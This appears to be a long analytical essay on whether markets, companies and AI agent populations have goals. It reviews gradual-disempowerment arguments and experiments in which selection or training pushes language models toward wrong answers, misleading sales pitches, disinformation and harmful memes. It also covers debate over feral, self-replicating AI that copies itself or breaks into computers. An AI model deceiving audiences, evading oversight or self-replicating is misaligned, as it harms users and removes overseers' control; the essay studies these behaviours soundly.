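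While explaining this idea, Critch wrote about a power-seeking business culture with an incentive to trick a rival culture into thinking that it wouldn't take over the world. People in a culture can deceive outsiders, but describing the culture itself as the deceiver makes it a character with a plan, which his account of the Production Web was meant to avoid.

The meetings have since become rarer in at least one industry. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), staff at the leading AI developers review only a small part of what their AI agents do, usually after other AI agents have checked it. The developers have reported that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The International AI Safety Report calls this danger *passive* loss of control. As *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains, people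 hand over important decisions because of competition or trust, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. This differs from *active* loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that get round or oppose oversight.

Critch seems to have been right that companies would cut back on checking. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that less checking also makes it easier for a misaligned AI to act on its own aims. Christiano's question about what the AI would do without meetings therefore matters more as companies hold fewer of them.

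### Steel and mining robots

Alexander had imagined a similar economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he described as inspired by Land. A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The company still makes money, but almost nobody's wishes play any part in what it does.

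Alexander imagines two companies that do not depend on people, even as customers. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses the robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Suppose a robot contains one tonne of steel and produces three tonnes before it wears out. Its steel can then buy three more robots, so a single robot leads to 59,049 after ten generations. In practice the companies would also need land, ore and electricity, whose owners might not accept payment in steel.

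More generally, Alexander doubted that the economy could lose its connection to people except by accident. The first companies must have sold to people, the next ones to those companies, and so on, so every chain of trade should lead back to a human customer. Every chain of ownership should likewise end with human shareholders. In one such accident, two pricing programs reacted to each other until they priced a book about fly genetics at more than $20 million.

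Small errors might also build up along a chain. If each of a hundred companies passed on 99% of what the company before it wanted, only 37% would remain at the end. But this assumes that the errors never cancel out and that nobody complains about the results. Alexander himself didn't expect an ascended economy, because he thought superintelligent AI would arrive before anyone had time to build one.

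He describes companies as having "a simple goal", to make money, and expects automated ones to look for loopholes in any rule that gets in their way. This description is more literally true of an automated company than of the companies Stross wrote about. If developers put a program in charge and train it to raise profits, the program may well hold that goal, with no reluctant staff to weaken it. Automation could therefore fill the Production Web with programs that hold goals, but the web and the economy as a whole would still have none.

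### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, draw on both Critch and Alexander, but they begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think another part is that these systems have always needed people in order to function, which is easier to miss because we have never seen a society where this wasn't true.

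In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore have to sell things that ordinary people want, and ordinary people can afford them because companies need their labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse an order. Ideas have needed human believers, so ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities.

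If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue, policed the streets and spread ideas, all these supports would weaken, even if no AI had seized power. Repairing one can damage another. For example, a government could replace lost wages with benefits, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument by citing states that live on oil money and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. These states show that the danger is real, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Pensioners also complicate the argument, because they do little paid work and yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them. However, pensioners can vote, and it is unclear how much influence a vote would have if nobody in power needed the voters for anything else. *Why do we need social singularity?*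 (2026) points out another weakness in accounts of gradual disempowerment: they assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption.

The argument partly answers Christiano's question of how shareholders could be harmed if their companies' AI served them faithfully. Many people own few shares or none, and they could lose their wages to a company whose AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Critch has become much more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

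### Who has the goal now?

For most of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues avoid attributing goals to societies. They call an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, so it can become misaligned without wanting anything. They also write that people and institutions following "their local incentives" could cause the whole disaster, with no deliberate action by AI.

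Kulveit and colleagues change their language when they reach the most extreme outcomes. They suggest that states might become "self-serving entities" that optimise for their own survival and view people as threats or inconveniences. It is easier to attribute such an aim to a state than to an economy, because a state has a cabinet, a budget and a chain of command, and may well be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. But they don't explain which officials or programs would hold the new aim, and their argument doesn't need anyone to hold it. A government that could manage without its citizens' taxes and labour might let their schools and hospitals decay without viewing the citizens as a threat.

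Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ascribe goals much more freely. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they count anything that can set goals as potentially in control. On this definition a company can "want" to maximise shareholder value without being conscious, and List and Pettit would probably agree up to this point.

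Chin and colleagues then apply the definition to the field of mathematics. They infer from the field's behaviour that its goal is to discover mathematical truths, but acknowledge that the field never explicitly set this goal. This fits poorly with their definition of control, half of which is the ability to set goals. It also isn't clear what the field's goal explains beyond the goals of individual mathematicians, who want to prove theorems just as the people walking to the restaurant want dinner.

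They are more careful about humanity, whose "goals" they put in quotation marks. They write that nobody sets these goals, which emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another. Yet one of their examples involves real decisions. Scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Historians can name the people who negotiated that ban in Montreal in 1987, but nobody could list the people who decided on a slow shift in public opinion caused by software that recommends whatever holds people's attention.

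The definition is most useful where it separates losing control from handing it to somebody else. Chin and colleagues describe courts dealing with fake evidence, which AI makes easy to produce but is still hard to check. A court with too much of it could become unable to establish what happened, although no AI would be running the court or trying to.

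## Language models under competitive pressure: two experiments

Critch and Alexander invented the companies in their stories, so they also decided how competition would affect those companies. Researchers have since put real language models under competitive pressure in small artificial markets. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues let unprofitable AI agents go bankrupt and replaced them with altered copies of profitable ones. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over customers, voters and social media users. In both experiments, some models became less reliable without being asked to.

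### Twenty agents doing sums

Each of Pilgrim's runs began with twenty agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In every round, all the agents were given the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. They could write out their working but had no calculator.

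Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer also brought a fine of 500. In the other, there were no fines, but each token (a word or piece of a word) cost 1 unit. Pilgrim and colleagues removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Each market had ten runs of 25 rounds.

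An agent in the fines market had to get four out of five answers right to break even. An agent that got every answer wrong went bankrupt in the third round. In the token market, an agent broke even if it wrote 100 tokens. The first agents wrote about 309, so a typical one went bankrupt in the fifth round.

The agents had no information about how the market paid them, how they were doing or the risk of bankruptcy, and no memory of earlier rounds. Claude also had no information about the market when it rewrote the prompts. Neither the agents nor Claude could plan, but selection could still operate because the prompts varied, copies resembled their parents, and profitable agents lasted longer.

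| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No payments, random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The prompts in the two markets diverged. Late prompts in the fines market included advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token runs, all the agents left at the end descended from the same one of the original twenty.

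Alchian argued in 1950 that competition could produce this kind of adaptation among firms that never calculated anything. A sceptic can always suspect that the real firms that survived had worked out the rules, but Pilgrim's agents couldn't have done so.

### Why accuracy fell when nobody charged for it

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market neither rewarded nor penalised it directly. Biologists call characteristics that change together *correlated traits*. For instance, poultry breeders who chose the fastest-growing chickens also got chickens with weaker legs. Similarly, a language model is much more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the steps than if it answers straight away, so pressure for short answers also makes wrong answers more likely.

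A simplified version of an equation that the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold used in 1983 makes this clearer:

change in accuracy = *A* × (pressure on accuracy) + *C* × (pressure on token use)

*A* is how much agents differ in accuracy in ways their copies inherit, and *C* is how much inherited accuracy and inherited token use rise and fall together. In the token market, the pressure on accuracy is zero and the pressure on token use is negative. Accuracy still falls because *C* is positive.

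Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between tokens and accuracy across all 1,751 agents (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation was almost as strong (0.78) among agents they had copied at random, so it comes from the model, not the market.

The token market therefore behaves as if its goal were short answers, and wrong answers are a side effect. Someone who thought wrong answers were the goal would make bad predictions about the market. For example, if the agents had calculators, they could be both brief and correct, and charging for tokens would probably do little harm to accuracy.

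A fine could also have reversed the result. By the last round, agents in the fines market were right 84 percentage points more often than those in the token market, and used 283 more tokens. If tokens cost 1 unit each, a fine above about 337 units per wrong answer would have favoured the accurate agents, although the pay for an answer would also have to rise to keep either kind of agent solvent. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that charges for both tokens and wrong answers, but haven't yet done so.

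### Copying at random

Claude might have changed the prompts in a particular direction regardless of what the market rewarded. For example, if it tends to add advice about being careful, accuracy would rise without any selection. To check, Pilgrim and colleagues ran ten populations in a *neutral condition* with no payments. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They point out that an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which language models passed down strategies for a game about giving, had no such comparison, so its results might partly reflect how models rewrite strategies.

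Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.039), but not after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running twelve tests (p = 0.117). With only ten runs, they can't rule out that rewriting tends to improve accuracy.

About half of the 57-point rise in the fines market also occurred without fines. The remaining gap, 94% against 67%, was significant. It may understate the effect of selection, because agents in the fines market rarely went bankrupt, so their prompts had been rewritten far fewer times. Token use rose by similar amounts in the fines market and the neutral condition, so the increase can't be attributed to selection.

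The fall in accuracy in the token market is much better evidence. Accuracy ended at 67% under random copying and 10% under the token charge, so selection had to overcome any tendency of the rewriting to make agents more careful.

Few customers would keep paying for sums that are wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that in some kinds of work nobody can check the answers or bothers to, while almost everyone who runs AI systems tries to save tokens. They also describe their design as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm", a standard engineering method in which people breed solutions to a problem. The agents don't trade or communicate, and they all run on one model.

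### Selling headphones to Dorothy

El and Zou used two small models with public weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a pitch for it. In the election task, it turned a real candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, and in the social media task it turned a news article into a post. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

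The audience was twenty characters played by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. One sample character lives in Kansas, has a dog called Toto and needs to see the Wizard of Oz. Another is a washed-up actor who hates his old catchphrase. The model being trained wrote two drafts, and each character wrote thoughts about both drafts and chose one of them.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they kept the draft that most of the characters preferred, threw the other away, and adjusted the model to make the winning draft more probable. Their second method, *text feedback*, added another task: the model also had to predict what the twenty characters had written. A vote shows only which draft won, while the comments may show which parts of it worked. Training with text feedback minimises

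−log P(winning draft) − [log P(comment 1) + … + log P(comment 20)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

El and Zou then had the characters choose between messages from a trained model and from the same model before training, for 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. If training made no difference, each version would win half the time. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales pitches won about 56.3% of the time. In their abstract, El and Zou call this a 6.3% increase in sales, but every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, so total sales couldn't change.

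### Large percentages of small numbers

Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of harm. These are the rates before and after training with text feedback.

| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language (elections) | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
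| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. That is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57, which was still more than Qwen produced after its increase.

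The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times. In two of the checks it found the same rate, 2.54%, for the trained and untrained versions, so the whole increase comes from the other check.

The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but the paper's tables pair these figures differently.

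| Training run | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Relative change in harms |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | Misrepresentation +5.7% |
| Sales: Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | Misrepresentation +14.0% |
| Elections: Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | Disinformation +26.2%, populism +8.5% |
| Elections: Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | Disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% |
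| Social media: Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation +188.6%, unsafe encouragement +16.3% |

Only the social media figures in the abstract come from a single run. Pairing figures from the same run makes the sales result look milder but the election disinformation result look worse, so the abstract's mismatched pairs don't consistently exaggerate the harm. Comparing the social media figures of 7.5 and 188.6 is also misleading, because the win rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, while the 188.6% is a relative increase in the disinformation rate, which rose by only 3.1 percentage points.

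"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o labelled a post as disinformation if it contained numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the source. In El and Zou's example, a post says that a bombing killed 80 people when the article says at least 78. By this definition, a true figure from another source would count as disinformation, but a lie that involved no quantities wouldn't. When people checked 20 examples of each harm, they agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 16 for unsafe encouragement and 18 for each of the others.

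El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation and populism again rose by nearly a fifth. Election disinformation didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The increases in misrepresentation and populism are therefore the more reliable findings, although the sales figures still come from very few pitches.

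### Did dishonesty pay?

Simulated customers may not choose as real people do, so El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches for 49 products. After excluding two participants who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices from 38 people. Participants picked the pitch from the trained version of Llama 520 times (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated audience. The test treats the choices as independent, but they came from the same few people and products, so the tiny p-value slightly overstates the strength of the evidence.

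The human check shows that the trained model sold better, but not that misleading people was the reason. That explanation is unlikely, because GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. If every one of those pitches went from winning half the time to winning every time, the win rate would rise by 1.3 percentage points, but it rose by 5.9. Most of the gain must have come from something GPT-4o didn't flag, such as livelier writing.

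Qwen's sales results are even harder to describe as trading honesty for success. After rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about nine pitches to fifteen, while the win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

El and Zou also have no equivalent of Pilgrim's neutral condition. Training a version of each model on drafts chosen at random would have separated the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of training a model on its own writing, which might by itself make the model less factually accurate.

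### Which one is Moloch?

Pilgrim's token market isn't a multipolar trap, because no agent's earnings depend on what the other agents do. The agents' average loss fell from about 209 units a round to 60 as their answers became shorter. Any customers who relied on the sums would have been worse off, but they weren't among the competitors.

El and Zou's task is closer to a trap. A shop that trains its model will take customers from a shop that doesn't. If both do, each is back to half the sales, and customers read more misleading pitches. Shops that would rather be honest would all be worse off. But the experiment didn't include shops with anything to lose, or a rival that adapted. During training, each model's drafts competed only with each other.

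Alexander also used the name Moloch to emphasise that nobody is behind the outcome, and Pilgrim's experiment fits that better. El and Zou's social media model was instructed to get the most likes and rewarded in training for pleasing the audience, so somebody had chosen its aim. Pilgrim and colleagues chose their market's payment rule, but neither they nor the agents were trying to produce wrong answers.

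*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between development and evolution. It treats training a single model as development, like the growth of one organism, and places evolution among whole models, as people copy some, modify them and abandon others. By this standard, El and Zou studied development. Pilgrim and colleagues studied something closer to evolution, although the prompts evolved and the model stayed the same. A Language Log post about El and Zou's paper, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, says that the evolutionary forces in Alexander's essay apply to AI agents "in exactly the same way" as to people, but this describes Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment better than El and Zou's.

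### Agents that know they can be eliminated

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) told its agents that they could be eliminated, whereas Pilgrim's agents were not told that they could go bankrupt. In each round, an agent read about a real event, chose a meme and an online community to post it in, and earned "karma" based on votes. Some of the memes contained harmful material, such as slurs or false claims about a public figure. In the high-pressure version, the prompt included a target of 50,000 karma and a warning that any agent that missed it would be removed from the simulation.

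All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61%. Sakib and colleagues tested the effects of different parts of the prompt on three of the models. A higher target alone raised harmful choices by 9 points on average, and adding the threat of elimination brought the rise to 29 points. Telling the agents that they had been losing, or blaming them for it, did not increase harmful choices further.

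When three models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they recommended harmful memes even more often, by about 9 points. This is evidence against the idea that the agents were trying to survive. Sakib and colleagues suggest that the models expect provocative content to do well.

That expectation was wrong. Harmful memes could earn more karma, but moderators removed 30% of them, so on average they earned less than harmless ones. In a tournament of all ten models, the three that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, and the two that chose the most came last. Copying the five most successful models, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with their agents, would have cut the average share of harmful choices from 46% to 29%. The successful models may have had other advantages too, but selection on karma would have reduced the harm that the agents' own plans produced.

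Sakib and colleagues also conclude that punishment doesn't deter the agents. Agents chose a harmful meme 63% of the time after moderators had removed their last post, and 35% of the time after a round without a removal. But the agents that post the most harmful memes also have the most posts removed, so two agents that ignored punishment completely could produce a similar gap. If one chose harmful memes 90% of the time and the other 20%, and moderators removed 30% of harmful posts, harmful choices would follow 77% of removals and 51% of other rounds. The tournament figures are therefore no evidence that punishment made agents choose harmful memes more often, though it clearly didn't stop them from choosing them.

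### Seven agents and too few charging points

Competition can also go badly without bankruptcies or threats. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, as electric cars might compete for charging points. If more agents tried to use it than it could hold, it overloaded, and the agents that had held back won the round. Otherwise the agents that had tried won.

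In the simplest population, each agent tried for a place at random, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. The most sophisticated population used several different language models to forecast demand, learned from experience and formed groups. With one place for seven agents, the sophisticated population overloaded the system 91.5% of the time. By my calculation, the random one would do so 26% of the time. When there were places for well over half of the agents, the sophisticated population almost never caused an overload and did better than the random one. The advantage switched at about 0.5 places per agent, whether there were 7, 11 or 15 agents.

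Johnson concludes that this ratio decides whether sophistication helps or harms. The design of the agents probably explains much of that. Each had a disposition *p* between 0 and 1, and tried to use the resource with probability

*p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

where *f* is the forecast chance that there will be room. An agent with a *p* of 1 follows the forecast, and one with a *p* of 0 does the opposite. Johnson spread the starting dispositions evenly, so they averaged one half. If the forecasts agree, the average probability of trying is then *f*/2 + (1 − *f*)/2, which is one half whatever the forecast. About three or four agents out of seven will try, which is too many for two places and comfortable for five.

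This also explains which agents won. With one place, the usual forecast was that there would be no room. Agents that followed the forecasts held back and won 84% of the time in the population with groups, while the contrary ones tried to get in and overloaded the system. Johnson gave the random agents another advantage by building the right ratio into them. The experiment is good evidence that the same agents can do well or badly depending on how much there is to share, as the fish farmers did when the price of a filter changed. It is weaker evidence that intelligence caused the trouble, because the models were tiny by current standards, although Johnson reports that larger commercial ones did worse in the same game.

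### Breeders and ecosystems

Pilgrim and colleagues wanted to bring evidence to a dispute that had relied mostly on argument. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. According to the philosopher Maarten Boudry's summary in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Hendrycks thinks that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection and will favour selfish systems.

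*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) replies that AI systems are more like farm animals than wild ones, because people decide which systems to copy and prefer obedient and helpful ones. Natural selection produces selfishness when organisms reproduce without anybody's permission. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent machines that "go feral" and reproduce unsupervised could be a grave danger.

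In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made much the same distinction. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, was an ecosystem. Parasites evolved in it, followed by parasites of the parasites. Tierra's programs never left their sandbox, but Müller and colleagues think current AI development is moving towards ecosystems.

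They also argue that nobody controls all the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and a platform may favour versions that hold people's attention even if the developer wanted a docile assistant. Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan, and dogs didn't become wild. If a company breeds an addictive AI, we should blame the company's pursuit of profit, as we do with cigarettes. That seems right about who is responsible, but assigning blame does little to protect users.

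Müller and colleagues also argue that farmers breed animals for milk or meat, while developers breed AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control animals. Boudry points to chess programs, which have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. Chess is a poor test, because a chess program can only choose moves.

In their July 2026 *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Such self-copying removes one obstacle to evolution, though it isn't yet evolution.

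In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may not understand what they are breeding, and says that dog breeders never did either. He objects more strongly to talk of AI deception. A moth whose wings imitate a predator's eyes doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but its genes spread if it fools birds. He argues that nothing similar happens to a language model, because once people are using it, its future copies don't depend on how well it deceives them.

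A model's success does not affect what it writes later if nobody retrains or replaces the model. But El and Zou's training made misleading drafts more probable when they pleased the audience, so success did affect what the model wrote later. Developers who train models on users' reactions could create the same feedback unintentionally. Boudry replies to such worries that companies notice deceptive behaviour and train against it, but they can do this only for the deception they notice.

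Pilgrim's experiment is a case of breeding by either side's definition, since the researchers wrote the rules and made the copies. It supports Müller and colleagues' point that breeders can get traits they never chose, which here took only 25 rounds. It doesn't show that AI systems are about to go feral, because none of the agents tried to avoid removal or copy itself, and one sensible fine would have restored accuracy.

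Feral systems would be much harder to correct. Müller and colleagues compare trying to wipe them out with using antibiotics, which leaves the resistant germs to multiply. Boudry agrees, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won in decades. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. Both of Boudry's comparisons involve opponents that adapt at roughly similar speeds. He accepts that an AI that improved itself fast enough would be an exception, but thinks that very unlikely.

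The two sides agree that nobody should release self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues also want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. It is hard to see how any authority could achieve this for models that people have already downloaded, or for prompts, which anyone can copy and paste.

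Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody can measure it. Pilgrim's neutral condition suggests one way to do that. A regulator could compare how a population of agents changes in use with how it changes when people copy agents at random, and a larger gap would indicate stronger selection. The gap wouldn't show whether the change was dangerous, since selection in the fines market made the agents better at their job.

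## What agent language does to prediction and blame

Boudry's objection to the word "deception" assumes that describing something as an agent changes what people expect of it. Psychologists have tested a version of this assumption using stock market reports.

### When the Nasdaq climbs

In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) distinguished two ways of describing share prices. Agent metaphors present a movement as something the market does, as in "the Nasdaq climbed higher", while object metaphors present it as something that happens to the market, as in "the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff". The Nasdaq is an index of thousands of share prices, so unlike a company, it has no staff whose intentions "climbed" could describe.

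In the main experiment, students at Cornell University read about six days of trading, three on which the index rose and three on which it fell. They saw each day's prices as either a graph or a table, along with a television commentator's remark that used an agent metaphor, an object metaphor or neither. They then predicted the next day's closing price on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher), where 4 meant no change. These are the average predictions of the students who saw graphs.

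| Commentary | After a rise | After a fall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphor | 4.73 | 3.22 | 1.51 |
| Object metaphor | 4.28 | 3.73 | 0.55 |
| No metaphor | 4.37 | 3.95 | 0.42 |

All three groups tended to expect the trend to continue, but the tendency was about three times as strong after agent metaphors. Daily share price movements are close to random, so the students had no good reason for the extra confidence.

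Across graphs and tables together, the effect was fairly small. After accounting for the experiment's other factors, the choice of metaphor explained about 4% of the remaining variation in students' own forecasts. The equivalent figure was about 13% for a separate question, which asked what the commentator expected to happen.

Morris and colleagues think that readers who picture a climber assume the climber has a goal and will keep going. But the students may have taken "climbed" as a sign that an expert commentator was confident, and followed that expert. When Morris and colleagues controlled for what students thought the commentator expected, the metaphor had no significant further effect on the students' own forecasts. They reply that students who were following an expert would have done so with tables as well as graphs, whereas the metaphor had a clear effect only with graphs. This reply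 is weak because the difference between graphs and tables wasn't statistically significant for the students' own forecasts.

The paper also reports 64 participants, but its statistical tests imply 108. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, so the result is best treated as suggestive.

The evidence about when commentators use agent metaphors is better. Morris and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of share indices from a nightly programme on the business channel CNBC in the first half of 2000. About 39% used agent metaphors and 30% used object metaphors. The more an index had gained that day, the larger the share of agent metaphors (a correlation of 0.27) and the smaller the share of object metaphors (−0.33). They found the same pattern in 774 descriptions from the following winter, after a long fall in the market.

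Morris and colleagues tested whether commentators talk this way because they like rising prices. They asked Stanford students to describe price charts aloud, and told some of them that the line tracked California's energy shortages, so a rise was bad news. These students also used more agent language for rises than for falls. Morris and colleagues suggest that people associate upward movement with living things, because objects such as stones don't move uphill on their own.

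They add that television commentary may have helped to inflate share prices in the late 1990s, because it described rising prices in language that makes people expect further rises. This claim goes well beyond their evidence, because the students in the forecasting experiment never bought or sold anything.

Personifying the market can also make people more careful. The investor Benjamin Graham advised readers to imagine a salesman called Mr Market, who offers to sell them a company every day. He asks far too much when he is manic and far too little when he is depressed. Someone who thinks of the market this way won't expect a rise to continue just because prices rose today. The verb "climbed" therefore misleads people because the character it suggests is a determined one. A reader of market news may attribute a want to the market without noticing, because of a verb, whereas someone who takes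 Dennett's intentional stance does so on purpose.

### Plans without pain

It makes more sense to say that a company wants something than that a share index does. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate how natural it sounded to attribute mental states to an imaginary company, Acme, on a scale from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). Sentences about what Acme believed, wanted, knew, intended or had decided averaged between 5.2 and 6.6, while those about experiences such as joy and pain averaged between 2.1 and 4.7.

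Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated the test with 51 people and found much the same division.

| Acme Corporation… | Average rating |
|---|---|
| intends to release a new product this January | 6.5 |
| wants to change its corporate image | 6.1 |
| is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | 4.0 |
| is now experiencing great joy | 2.9 |
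| is getting depressed | 1.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |

Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think companies can have plans but not conscious experiences. Sytsma and Machery proposed a simpler explanation, that people associate joy with smiling and laughing, which a company can't do. When they asked another group about physical actions, "Acme is building a new factory" scored 6.7 and "Acme is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. People can find the second sentence odd without having a theory of consciousness.

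Knobe and Prinz had also found that "Acme is upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 5.3, while "Acme is feeling upset" scored only 1.9. They took this to show that the word "feeling" lowered the score. But only the first sentence mentions the ruling. When Sytsma and Machery moved the ruling to the other sentence, "Acme is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 3.9 and "Acme is upset" scored 3.0. People do seem to attribute plans but not pain to companies, but their reasons remain unclear.

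A sentence can also sound natural because people take it as shorthand. "Acme wants a new image" might just mean that Acme's managers want one. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, tested this by giving 116 people at Yale stories in which a group and its members differed. In one, some members of a community association want punk at an event and others want classical, each side dislikes the other's choice, and the association settles on classic rock. In another, opponents of the death penalty set up a history society with exactly the same members as their campaign.

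In stories like the first, people tended to say that the group had the preference or knowledge but that none of its members did. In stories like the second, they said that all the members had an aim but that the group did not. So when people say that a group wants something, they don't always mean that its members want it. These judgements fit List and Pettit's theory, in which a board's view can differ from its directors' views.

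Jenkins and colleagues then scanned the brains of 19 people as they read sentences about a man called George Hailwood, a company called United Food Corp., or neither. For example, George was sure that rutabaga production was going down, the company was sure of it, or statistics showed it. Brain regions usually active when people think about other people's thoughts were more active for both George and the company than for the statistics. Activity in these regions did not differ significantly between George and the company. The same was true when participants predicted whether George or the company would recall contaminated asparagus or cover up the problem.

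With only 19 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, and some participants may have been picturing the company's managers. But if people do reason about companies much as they reason about George, that would help explain why someone who accepts that a firm wants money may also expect it to bear grudges, though Jenkins and colleagues didn't test that expectation.

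### Where the blame goes

People tend to hold someone responsible if they think that person can plan, and to want to protect someone they think can suffer, according to research summarised in *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). If people think a company can plan but can't suffer, they will therefore find it easy to blame the company without pitying it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes experiments in which people thought an organisation had done more harm than an individual who had done the same thing.

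People who blame a company might blame its staff less. The psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young (2011) found in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* that the more people saw a group as having a mind of its own, the less mind they attributed to each member. Participants also tended to hold those members less responsible for their own actions, according to Live Science's *How We Assign Blame for Corporate Crimes*.

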